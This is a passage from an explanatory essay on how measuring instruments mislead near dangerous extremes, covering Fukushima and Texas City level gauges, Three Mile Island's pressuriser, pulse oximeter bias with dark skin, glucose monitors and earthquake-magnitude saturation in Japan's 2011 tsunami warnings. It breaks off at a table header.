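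High pressure normally keeps the reference water from boiling even when the pipe is hot, but if the pressure drops, the water can boil away. A broken pipe has the same effect. The NRC explains that the water flashes to steam and every channel that shares the broken column gives a false high reading. The most likely ways to lose reference water therefore all make the level look safer than it is.

The gauge also stops tracking the vessel level once it drops below the point where the variable leg joins, because the water left in that leg no longer follows the vessel. The reading then depends only on the water in the pipes, and it rises as the reference column shrinks.

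### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. A timeline from the American Nuclear Society records the loss of all alternating-current power at 15:37, and the water level indication failed with it. At 21:19 a gauge on Unit 1 showed the water 0.2 m above the top of the fuel. TEPCO, the plant's operator, later concluded that the true level had already fallen below the bottom of the fuel. The fuel in such a reactor is nearly 4 m long, so the reading was too high by about 4 m or more.

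The reading was also increasing, although the reactor's water was boiling off and none was entering. TEPCO reasoned that only a falling reference column could explain this. No working instrument recorded the true level that night, so the conclusion is an inference, but a strong one, because the vessel could not have been filling up.

A second channel, B, read about 0.80 m lower than the first. TEPCO suggests that the water column in B's reference leg had lost less height because about 3 m of extra horizontal pipe provided more water to boil away. The 0.80 m gap was little indication that both readings were off by several times that amount.

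According to TEPCO, water in the reactor-side pipe also began to evaporate after 06:30 on 12 March, perhaps because molten fuel had fallen through the vessel and heated the space around it. This loss increases the pressure difference and lowers the reading, so a fall at this stage was no more informative than the earlier rise. Once both pipes have dried out, the reading can hold steady however much water the vessel contains.

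Two months later, TEPCO's *Reactor Core Status of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* (2011), dated 15 May, confirmed after calibration of the gauge that the water level was lower than indicated. It also gave a provisional analysis in which the fuel pellets had melted and dropped to the bottom of the vessel relatively soon after the tsunami. TEPCO added that the vessel was by then at 100–120 °C and that cooling was stable.

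In June, TEPCO planned to refill the reference leg and use it to measure the reactor's pressure. TEPCO's *Installment of temporary pressure indicator of Unit 1* (2011) includes a diagram that marks two elevations 18.2 m apart and gives the pressure from the water between them as about 0.18 megapascals, which agrees with the density of cool water. Losing 3 m of that water would change the pressure by 0.03 megapascals. This is a small error when measuring the pressure of a reactor running at 7 megapascals, but it moves the indicated water level by 3 m.

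Refilling works only if the surroundings are cool enough. TEPCO's *Operation of Filling Water to Reactor Water Level Gauge in Unit 2* (2011) describes an attempt on another of the damaged reactors. Workers filled the pipes in late June, but the space around the pipes was hotter than the boiling point of water, and TEPCO estimated that the water had evaporated. TEPCO tried again in October, when the temperature had dropped to around 85 °C.

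For Unit 3, TEPCO has reconstructed the water level between 04:00 and 14:00 on 13 March by dividing the record into five periods and estimating the levels in the vessel and the gauge's pipes for each. This slow work was possible only with hindsight. On the night of 11 March, the operators had a gauge reading that suggested the fuel was under water. The reactor had already lost its cooling, so the gauge did not cause the meltdown. It is hard to know whether an accurate reading would have got water into the vessel sooner, but it would have removed one reason to think there was still time.

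### Earlier warnings in the United States

Reactor operators had known about overheated reference legs for decades. In *Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation in BWRS* (1984), the NRC told operators of American boiling-water reactors that high temperatures in the drywell, the containment space around the vessel, could cause errors in water level readings. It asked them either to prevent the reference legs from overheating or to reduce their vertical drop inside the drywell.

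Reducing the column's vertical drop through the hot space limits the error, because only the water there is likely to boil away. The NRC's criterion was that, with the worst boiling and a true level just above the lower connection, the gauge should read no higher than the bottom of its normal operating range. A gauge that met this criterion could still be wrong by metres, but it would not give a reassuring mid-range reading when the water was nearly gone.

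A second threat is dissolved gas, which can disturb the gauge without any extra heat. Steam entering a condensing chamber carries small amounts of gas that do not condense, mainly hydrogen and oxygen that radiation splits from water. Some of this gas dissolves in the reference leg and builds up over months of normal operation. If the reactor then loses pressure, the gas bubbles out, as it does from an opened bottle of fizzy water, and pushes water out of the leg. The NRC later credited the engineer Paul Blanch with bringing the matter to its attention.

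Early estimates of the error differed widely. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992), the operator of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut calculated that some of its gauges could read as much as 15 to 20 feet (4.6 to 6.1 m) too high after a rapid loss of pressure. The association of boiling-water reactor owners replied that the error would not exceed 4 inches (10 cm) if the pipes followed the manufacturer's recommendations. Neither figure was measured, and Millstone's was a deliberately cautious upper bound.

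The owners' own analysis soon acknowledged a larger problem. The NRC's *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992) reports that the owners found significant errors were possible if a reactor with gas in its reference legs abruptly dropped below 450 pounds per square inch, about 30 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC nevertheless allowed the plants to keep running while they prepared repairs. Its reasons were:

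- In the accidents it examined, the falling water level would start the emergency cooling systems well above 450 pounds per square inch, before the gauges went wrong.
- Each plant had two or four reference columns. Leakage and pipe layout affect how much gas each one holds, so the columns were unlikely to have the same error, and a mismatch would alert the operators.
- Operators had other readings to consult, such as containment pressure, and instructions to flood the vessel if they could not determine the level.

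It also expected a gradual loss of pressure to produce a smaller error.

Five months later, an event at WNP-2, a plant in Washington State, contradicted that expectation. The NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) reports that on 21 January 1993, during a normal, slow cooldown, operators saw a sustained level error of 0.81 m that took about two hours to disappear. The NRC concluded that the problem was "real and not theoretical" and that it also affected slow depressurisations.

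The event also showed that the argument about emergency cooling was incomplete. The 1992 analysis covered accidents that began at full power, when the gauges would still be accurate as the water dropped. But a reactor can also lose water while it is cooling down, for instance if someone opens the wrong valve and drains the vessel through a pipe. Automatic systems normally close the pipe when the level gets low, but large errors in several gauges could prevent this. The owners calculated that, for the worst drain path, the core could reach 1,100 °C in as little as 16 minutes if nothing replaced the water.

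In the bulletin, the NRC asked operators to start watching their level gauges more closely, tighten control over valves that could drain the vessel, and warn staff about misleading readings, all within 15 days. It asked them to complete extra training by 30 July and to modify the equipment at the first cold shutdown after that date, without waiting for the next refuelling. These were requests, but an operator that declined had to report its alternative plan.

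Millstone Unit 1 was exempt because it had already made such a change, and the NRC (1993) confirmed in August that Pilgrim, a plant in Massachusetts, had installed something similar. The usual remedy was a backfill line, which feeds a small flow of fresh water through the reference leg so that gas-rich water cannot collect there. Reference legs still need careful handling, however. In one case the NRC describes, a technician opened the wrong valve because the job plan specified it. This let air into a reference leg and disabled the instruments for an emergency cooling system until workers refilled the pipe.

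### A submerged displacer at Texas City

Refineries often measure level with a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid. The liquid pushes up on the weight with a force equal to the weight of the liquid it displaces, so the displacer seems lighter as more of it goes under. An instrument senses the change and converts it into a level. If a length s of a displacer of total length S is under liquid of density ρ, the reading is

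m = 100% × (ρ/ρ_c) × (s/S),

where ρ_c is the density at which a fully submerged displacer reads 100%. Once the liquid covers the displacer, s/S stays at 1 and the reading depends only on density. Adding more liquid has no effect, but heating the liquid lowers the reading.

An accident disturbed a level gauge in this way on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes it in detail. Operators were restarting a 52 m tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The tower's displacer gauge could measure the liquid level only over a 1.5 m span within the bottom 2.7 m. During the night, a worker filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. Operators resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. while the valve that let liquid out of the bottom was closed.

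| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Level calculated by the CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 13:14, liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe leading to the relief valves. The valves opened, and flammable liquid flowed into a disposal drum and then shot out of an open stack. The vapour ignited at 13:20. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

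Tests after the accident explain the readings. The submerged gauge read 100% in a liquid with a relative density of 0.705, meaning 0.705 times the density of water. When the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base was at about 149 °C and had a relative density of about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, the reading operators saw. The cold feed had a relative density of 0.67, for which the same calculation gives 95%, a little below the 97% to 99% displayed early that day.

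Heat raised the liquid level in the tower while lowering the gauge reading. Outflow did not begin until 12:59, and by 13:04 more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it. But the remaining liquid was expanding as it warmed, so the level kept rising. The outflow made this worse for a time, because the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed.

A better calibration would have helped. The gauge's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower served another process with a different liquid, and technicians did not normally receive it. If they had calibrated the gauge for a relative density of 0.55, it would have stayed at or above 100% throughout the heating, showing that the displacer was submerged, though it still could not have distinguished 3 m of liquid from 48 m.

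The falling reading also matched what the board operator expected, because he had seen the level drop in earlier startups as the tower warmed. He believed conditions were safe as long as the gauge stayed within its span. Operators routinely filled the tower above the 50% in the written procedure, because losing the flow from the bottom could damage the furnace. One high-level alarm, set at 72%, sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all day, but operators could learn little from it because startups usually went past 72%.

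A separate high-level switch should have tripped at 7.9 feet (2.4 m), but its worn parts were binding and it never tripped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had for years been too dirty to use. Supervisors knew before the startup that the level gauge needed repair but postponed the work.

The flow readings were enough to expose the error. At 10:10, about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, or 132 cubic metres an hour. The tower was 3.8 m across, so with nothing leaving, the level would rise by nearly 12 m an hour. Starting from 4 m at 9:51, it would reach about 20 m by 11:16, as the CSB also calculated. One meter wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even after subtracting that flow, the level would rise by about 9 m an hour. A steady reading near the bottom of the tower therefore could not be correct. Yet the CSB found that the control display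 did not make the imbalance clear, and the screen that showed liquid leaving the unit did not show liquid entering it.

The drum that received the overflow had its own alarm, which also failed to warn anyone in time. The alarm's float had a hole and had filled with fluid. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, often by pushing the float up with a metal rod. This showed that the switch worked when the float rose, but not that the float would rise in liquid. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have revealed the fault. Using the rod is like testing a radiation meter with an electronic pulser in place of the detector, since both tests skip the part most exposed to the hazard.

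The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that the American Petroleum Institute adopted a CSB recommendation to have designers of pressure-relief systems treat overfilling as a potential hazard. The institute's 2014 guidance includes this change and also requires safer alternatives to open stacks where a release could form an explosive cloud. These measures reduce the harm from an overfilled tower but do not improve a submerged displacer's measurement of the liquid level.

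### The pressuriser level at Three Mile Island

During the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the water-level gauge that operators were watching was broadly right, so the case is only superficially similar. The gauge showed a high level, and operators cut back the emergency water supply while the core was becoming uncovered.

Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling in the core. A separate tank, the pressuriser, contains water with a cushion of steam above it. In normal operation the rest of the system is full, so any water gained or lost changes the level in the pressuriser. Operators could therefore use that level to judge how much water the whole system held. They had no gauge for the level in the reactor vessel.

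That morning, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened and failed to close. As water and steam escaped, the pressure fell, and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressuriser. Suppose the main system holds 300 cubic metres of water and the pressuriser holds 20. If 30 cubic metres of water escape while 40 cubic metres of steam form in the main system, the main system is left with 260 cubic metres of water and the pressuriser with 30. The total has fallen from 320 to 290, but the pressuriser level has risen by half.

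The operators' training had stressed the danger of letting the pressuriser fill completely, since without its steam cushion it could no longer control the pressure. They therefore reduced the emergency injection. The water level in the reactor vessel eventually fell below the top of the core, and roughly half of the fuel melted. A light on the control panel misled them in a similar way. It worked correctly, going out when the relief valve received the signal to close, but the valve was still open.

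One can distinguish the two kinds of error by imagining a trusted reference measuring the same quantity as the gauge at the same moment. At Fukushima or Texas City, the reference reading would have differed from the gauge's. At Three Mile Island, a second pressuriser gauge would have shown the same level as the first, and recalibrating either one would have changed nothing. Operators were using the level in one tank to judge how much water covered the core, after steam had made the tank level an unreliable guide. The remedy was to measure something more directly related to the danger, such as the level in the vessel or the temperature at the top of the core, though even the temperature printout did not show the highest readings.

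A wrong reading is harder to distinguish from a wrong inference inside the instrument. The transmitter at Fukushima may have measured its pressure difference correctly, and the Texas City gauge sensed a real change in buoyancy. Their readings were inaccurate because they were labeled as water or liquid levels, and the conversion from pressure or buoyancy to level no longer held. At Three Mile Island, the conversion that failed was in the operators' reasoning, so no check on the gauge could have revealed it.

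Both kinds of error can lead to the same mistake. In 1992, the NRC described an inaccurate pressuriser gauge at Millstone Unit 3, where gas had collected in the condensing chambers. In normal operation, the plant's operator observed errors of up to 3.6% of full scale. Two reactor manufacturers calculated that gas release during a rapid loss of pressure in certain accidents could make such a gauge read about 40% of full scale too high. The NRC found only two harmful actions that this error might prompt operators to take, which were stopping emergency injection too early and failing to restart it.

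It judged the risk limited because operators no longer relied mainly on pressuriser level to decide when to stop injection. Their procedures told them to first check the vessel level, how far the coolant was below its boiling point, and whether the pressure was steady or rising. Those checks would help protect operators from being misled by a faulty pressuriser gauge, or by an accurate one when the system was full of steam.

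## Pulse oximeters and calibration that stops short of the danger

The level gauge at Texas City misled operators partly because its calibration data were for a different liquid. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, has a similar weakness. Makers calibrate it on healthy volunteers, but doctors rely on it most for very sick patients, who may have lower blood oxygen, weaker circulation or darker skin than the volunteers.

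### From two colours of light to an oxygen reading

Haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, carries oxygen around the body. Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures it in a sample of arterial blood, and doctors treat the result as the true value. Low saturation is dangerous, so the harmful error is a reading that is too high, as with the blood pressure cuff.

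Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, describe the principle. The oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs about ten times as much of the red light as haemoglobin with oxygen, while in the infrared the oxygen-carrying form absorbs more. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through dips with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal, AC, by the steady part, DC, which largely removes the effect of bone, skin and the brightness of the lamp. It then calculates

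R = (AC_red/DC_red)/(AC_infrared/DC_infrared).

A higher R means more absorption of red light and therefore less oxygen. If light travelled straight through the finger, R would depend on the saturation S (as a fraction) through

R = [0.32·S + 3.23·(1 − S)]/[1.21·S + 0.69·(1 − S)],

where the numbers are the relative absorption of haemoglobin with and without oxygen, in red light on the top line and infrared on the bottom. By this formula, an R of 1 means a saturation of 74%. A typical oximeter would show about 85%. The formula fails because tissue scatters light, so red and infrared light travel paths of different lengths. Makers therefore measure R in people whose saturation they know from blood samples, and fit a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation to such a curve is 110 − 25R, in per cent.

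In practice, dividing by DC doesn't completely cancel the effect of skin pigment, even though pigment contributes to the steady part of the signal and so should cancel. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, suggests that pigment changes the relationship between the transmitted light and the oxygen level. One plausible mechanism is that pigment absorbs the shorter wavelengths within each beam more strongly, which slightly changes the colour of the light that reaches the blood. On the approximate curve, an error of only 0.1 in R moves the reading by 2.5 points.

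### Why the curve comes from healthy volunteers

Makers need to test the accuracy of pulse oximeters on people whose oxygen they have lowered, because no laboratory device can replace a human finger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in its draft guidance for makers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), that electronic simulators may not reproduce all the bodily and optical factors that affect an oximeter. It considers them unsuitable for testing the accuracy of saturation readings.

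In a controlled desaturation study, healthy adults breathe gas mixtures low in oxygen while staff draw arterial blood and record the oximeter's reading at the same time. The draft guidance recommends that the paired readings span saturations from 70% to 100%. Going much lower would endanger volunteers who gain nothing from the experiment. Readings below 70% are therefore extrapolated from the calibration curve, and the usual study does not check their accuracy.

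Doctors usually act well above 70%, so the calibration range covers the levels at which they make decisions, but calibration doesn't reproduce the patients' condition. A person in shock may have so little blood flow in the fingers that the pulsing part of the signal is tiny (the FDA gives 0.3% as an example). Martin and colleagues cite evidence that poor blood flow worsens the error related to skin tone. A curve that is accurate at 80% in a healthy volunteer may be off by several percentage points at 80% in a patient with failing circulation.

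### How one accuracy figure hides an error at low saturation

Makers summarise an oximeter's accuracy with a single number, the accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS. For every pair of readings, they subtract the blood result from the oximeter's reading and square the difference. They then average the squares and take the square root. The average of a set of squared differences always equals the square of the average difference plus the variance, so

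A_RMS = √(bias² + SD²),

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. The FDA's draft recommends an A_RMS below 3 percentage points.

Suppose an oximeter has random error with an SD of 1.5 points at every saturation level, and it reads 4 points too high in the lowest third of readings but has no bias elsewhere.

| Readings | Bias | SD | A_RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +4.0 | 1.5 | 4.27 |
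| Other two-thirds | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| All together | +1.33 | 2.41 | 2.75 |

The pooled figure of 2.75 is within the limit, although the device fails by a wide margin at the low saturations where accuracy matters most. An alarm set at 88% would sound at a true saturation of about 84%. If the patient's saturation were falling by one point a minute, that would be four minutes late. The bias in the lowest third could reach 4.5 points before the pooled figure hit 3. (The FDA wants the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 3, so a result of 2.75 would pass only if its margin of error were under a quarter of a point.)

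When a study contains fewer low readings, pooling can hide a larger error in them. Martin and colleagues collected 5,656 blood samples in intensive care, and only 95 showed a saturation below 88%. With that mix and the same random error, a bias of about 20 points below 88% would still give a pooled A_RMS of 3. The FDA's draft guards against such extreme dilution by recommending that at least 30% of the pairs fall in each of three bands (70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%), but the device in the table would still pass.

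### Hidden low oxygen by race

Sjoding and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to errors of this kind in hospitals. They used patient records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within minutes of them. For readings of 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, they counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%, a condition called occult hypoxaemia. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, the rate was 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

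Larger studies have mostly found smaller gaps in the same direction. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes work by Henry and colleagues on 26,603 intensive-care patients. Hidden low oxygen occurred in 3.6% of the white patients, 6.2% of the Black patients, and 6.6% of the Asian and American Indian patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* analysed 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 patients and found rates of 5.8% for white children and 9.6% for Black children.

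The average errors look too small to explain these gaps. In about 151,000 operating theatre records, which the review attributes to Burnett and colleagues, the oximeters read an average of 0.2 points too low for white patients and 0.6 too high for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1 points. The wider scatter would produce more cases of hidden low oxygen among Black patients even if the average errors were identical. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which covers general wards of the US Veterans Health Administration from 2013 to 2019, also found greater bias and scatter in Black patients. Even after a blood sample had agreed well with the oximeter, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one.

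It is less certain that these errors change patients' outcomes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about disparities in outcomes. Patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than patients without it, but they also have less oxygen in their blood. A fair test would compare them with patients whose oxygen was just as low but whose oximeters showed it.

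### Two objections to studies of hospital records

Race is a poor proxy for skin tone. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, published in 2025, points out that skin tone varies widely among Black and Asian Indian people and that hospitals do not routinely measure it. Grouping people with light and dark skin under one label would make a real effect of pigment look smaller. But race is also associated with differences in illness and care, which could produce a gap between racial groups that has nothing to do with skin.

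Delays between the blood sample and the reading can also produce mismatches that are not oximeter errors, because a sick patient's saturation can change by several points in a few minutes. These mismatches probably inflate the rate of hidden low oxygen in every group, which is a good reason not to take the absolute figures literally. They would explain a gap between the groups only if the delays were longer, or the patients less stable, in one group. In the study of children, the median delay was four minutes for both Black and white patients, which makes longer delays an unlikely explanation but leaves open whether one group was less stable.

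### What direct measurement of skin tone found

Martin and colleagues' study largely avoids both problems. In 24 English intensive care units, staff placed oximeters on a patient's fingers, let the readings settle, recorded them and immediately took an arterial blood sample. The study tested five inexpensive models that the National Health Service had lent to people with covid-19 for use at home. It included 903 patients and 11,018 pairs of readings, and the team deliberately recruited a high proportion of patients with darker skin.

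To measure skin tone, staff held a spectrophotometer against the back of the patient's hand. This instrument gives the skin's lightness, L*, and its yellowness, b*, from which the researchers calculated the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*).

A lower angle means darker skin. The researchers compared a typical light-skinned patient (46°) with a typical dark-skinned patient (−44°).

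At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. The team counted a miss when the oximeter showed more than 94% and the blood sample showed 92% or less. Depending on the oximeter, the miss rate was between 1.2% and 26.9% for light skin and between 7.6% and 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common with dark skin.

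A shift this small can more than triple the rate at which an oximeter misses low oxygen. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the random error has an SD of 2 points, and the display rounds to whole numbers, so it shows more than 94%, and misses the low oxygen, when the underlying reading exceeds 94.5. With a bias of 0.5 points, a miss occurs when random error adds more than 3 points, which happens about 7% of the time. With a bias of 2 points, random error needs to add only more than 1.5 points, which happens about 23% of the time. Yet the A_RMS at this saturation rises only from 2.1 to 2.8, still below 3.

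Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones. Random error dominated A_RMS, and the higher readings for dark skin increased the bias at low saturations but could reduce it at high ones. They also note that the international standard for oximeters relies on A_RMS alone, requires data from only ten people and has no rule about skin tone.

All the patients in the study were on ventilators, and many may have had poor blood flow in their fingers, which could make the errors larger than in someone sitting at home. The team did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Its estimates for severe cases are also imprecise, because only 95 blood samples had an oxygen saturation below 88%.

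Martin and colleagues' figures for hidden low oxygen are also not comparable with Sjoding and colleagues', because they use different denominators. Sjoding and colleagues counted how many reassuring readings concealed a low saturation. That proportion rises when more patients have low oxygen, even if the oximeter is no worse. Martin and colleagues started with blood samples below 88% and counted how many had a reading above 92%, which comes closer to measuring the chance that an alarm will miss a patient in danger.

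### How far the error grows as saturation falls

All five oximeters read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, with a crossover point that differed between models. As with the blood pressure cuff, their readings change by less than the true value does. Dark skin raises the readings, which can reduce the error above the crossover but increases it below. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review of earlier studies, also concludes that the error in people with darker skin grows as saturation falls.

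The growth in error varies too much between oximeter models for a single figure to describe it. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* puts the usual overestimate in patients with darker skin at 2 to 4 points but doesn't break this down by saturation. The FDA's draft would allow a gap between skin-tone groups of up to 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and up to 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. These are tolerances, not measurements, but they roughly indicate how much worse the FDA expects oximeters to perform at lower saturations.

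In Henry and colleagues' data, hidden low oxygen among Black patients rose from 7.6% at readings of 92–95% to 36.0% at readings of 88–91%, but this is weak evidence that the oximeter's error grows rapidly as oxygen falls. A reading of 89% hides a true value below 88% if it is just over 1 point too high, whereas a reading of 94% must be more than 6 points too high. The rate would therefore rise steeply even if the oximeter were equally accurate at every level.

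Studies have produced conflicting results on whether skin tone affects oximeter accuracy in ordinary practice. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that judged skin tone subjectively. One, of 394 intensive-care patients, found a greater bias with darker skin, and the other, of 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients, found no effect. The error is largest at very low saturations, so a study with few such readings could easily miss it, which may explain some of the conflict. The choice of oximeter also matters. In a laboratory study that measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, nine of 11 models performed worse on volunteers with the darkest skin.

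A problem has also emerged in sleep medicine, where doctors look for brief dips in oxygen as well as low levels. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing interruptions visible in the airflow of Black participants than of white participants. An oximeter with a shallow calibration curve would understate every dip, which fits this result. But the study compared participants by race, and the size of a real dip also depends on the person's lungs and starting oxygen level.

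### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's current recommendations date from 2013 and, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, call for a study of at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. A device could therefore reach the market after tests on only two people with dark skin, too few to show how it performs across a range of darker skin tones.

The draft of 7 January 2025 is much more demanding. It recommends:

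- at least 150 healthy participants, with an average of 20 to 24 pairs of readings each and at least 3,000 pairs in total;
- at least a quarter of the participants in each of three groups on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10);
- an ITA of −50° or lower, measured on the forehead, for at least half of the darkest group.

A device should then have an overall A_RMS below 3 points, and its bias should vary by less than the 1.5- and 3.5-point limits both between the Monk groups and across a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor site.

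Martin and colleagues doubt that this is strict enough, because a 1.5-point difference is at the upper end of what they observed and came with large differences in missed cases. The criteria also limit only how much the bias differs between groups of people, not the bias itself. The device in the table, which reads 4 points too high at low saturations for people of every skin tone, could meet all three numerical criteria. A reviewer could still spot the problem in the plots of error against saturation that the draft asks makers to provide.

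The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not be legally binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction", outside the two priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of device announcements, showed no final version as of 25 November 2026. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page states that the new guidance will replace the 2013 document only once finalised.

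Some makers already report results by skin tone. In July 2026, Philips (2026) announced a new fingertip sensor with an A_RMS of 1.6 points and a difference of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. These are the company's own figures, and its announcement gives the skin-tone comparison only for saturations of 85% to 100%. The draft guidance sets a separate limit for saturations of 70% to 85%.

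### Glucose monitors at low glucose

Continuous glucose monitors raise similar problems for people with diabetes. A small sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes and sounds an alarm when the estimate falls too low, often at 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Severely low glucose can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness.

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags behind the level in the blood. If glucose falls steadily at 2 mg/dL a minute and the lag is eight minutes, the reading is 16 mg/dL too high, and an alarm set at 70 sounds at a true level of 54. Doctors generally treat levels below 54 as serious. If glucose falls twice as fast, the error doubles and the person has less time to eat some sugar.

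Makers usually summarise accuracy as the average percentage difference between the monitor and a blood test. Low readings are a small share of the total, so their errors hardly affect this average. If 5% of readings are low and have an average error of 25%, while the rest have an average error of 8%, the overall average is just under 9%.

Reporting the error separately for each range shows how accuracy differs between them. US rules for glucose monitors that connect to automated insulin pumps set separate accuracy limits for readings below 70 mg/dL, from 70 to 180, and above 180. In the lowest range, the main limit is in mg/dL rather than per cent, because the same error is a larger percentage of a lower reading.

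However, these rules sort the results by the monitor's reading rather than by the blood test. If a person's true level is 55 and the monitor shows 75, the rules count the error in the middle range, among a much larger number of normal readings. Sorting by the blood test would put it in the lowest range and show how often the monitor misses low glucose.

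## Scales and filters that cap or reject extreme readings

A pulse oximeter misreads very sick patients partly because its makers calibrated it on healthy ones. In other monitors, the sensor responds to the extreme, but the calculation that follows understates it, or a validity filter treats it as an error and hides it. Seismologists have long known that the scales they use can understate the largest earthquakes, and in 2011 this led Japan's tsunami forecasters to expect much smaller waves than those that came.

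### Why earthquake magnitudes stop rising

The older magnitude scales are based on the height of the waves that a seismometer records. After a correction for distance, waves ten times as high add one unit of magnitude. Each scale uses waves from a limited range of periods (the time from one crest to the next). Kanamori explains in *The energy release in great earthquakes* that such a scale saturates when the ruptured stretch of fault is longer than the waves used to measure it, which are usually 5 to 50 km long.

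A simplified fault shows why. It has ten equal patches that break one after another, each sending out a wave of the same height. If the waves have a short period, they arrive in turn. The ground shakes ten times as long as it would for one patch, but the peak barely changes, and neither does the magnitude. If the period is longer than the whole rupture lasts, the waves overlap and add up to a peak ten times as high, which raises the magnitude by one unit. In a real earthquake the short-period waves overlap a little, so the curve flattens gradually.

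The surface-wave magnitude, for decades the usual measure of large earthquakes, is based on waves with a period of 20 seconds. *Quantification of great earthquakes* (1978) gives their wavelength as about 50 km, much shorter than the faults of the greatest earthquakes, and *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1904 to 1952* (1977) reports that the scale saturates at about magnitude 8.0. Hanks and Kanamori (1979) attribute the saturation to measuring wave height in a narrow band of periods. The formula does not use longer waves, even if a seismometer records them well.

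Seismologists avoid this by working from the seismic moment, M₀, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that broke and the average distance it slipped. Kanamori estimated the energy released, W, as M₀/20,000 and defined the moment magnitude, M_w, through

log₁₀ W = 1.5·M_w + 11.8,

with W in ergs. Subtracting this equation for one earthquake from the same equation for another shows that a difference of ΔM in magnitude multiplies both the energy and the moment by 10^(1.5·ΔM). One unit is therefore a factor of about 32. This scale does not saturate, and it gives 9.5 for the Chilean earthquake of 1960.

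Moment magnitude takes longer to obtain because the long waves take longer to record, but a warning system needs a number within minutes. A magnitude based on the earliest waves can also reflect only the part of the fault that has broken so far. Ruptures typically spread at 2 to 3 km a second. At 2.5 km a second, a 400 km fault that starts to break at one end takes 160 seconds to finish, so a calculation made after one minute could reflect no more than 150 km of it.

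### The tsunami warnings of 11 March 2011

The Japan Meteorological Agency issues Japan's tsunami warnings. Its account of that day, *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), describes how the system worked. Tsunamis can reach the Japanese coast within minutes of an earthquake, too soon to simulate each one, so the agency had simulated many earthquakes in advance and stored the resulting wave heights. When an earthquake struck, a computer estimated its position and magnitude and looked up the closest match.

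The computer used the Japan Meteorological Agency's own magnitude scale, Mj, because an estimate is ready in three minutes. Moment magnitude takes about 15 minutes because the calculation uses ten minutes of data. Mj depends on the largest shaking at periods of up to about five seconds. According to the agency, waves with such short periods have almost the same amplitude in an earthquake well above magnitude 8 as in a smaller one.

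The earthquake struck at 14:46. The agency calculated an Mj of 7.9 and issued its first warning at 14:49, then the forecast heights a minute later. The table gives the forecasts for the three worst-hit prefectures.

| Time | Basis | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
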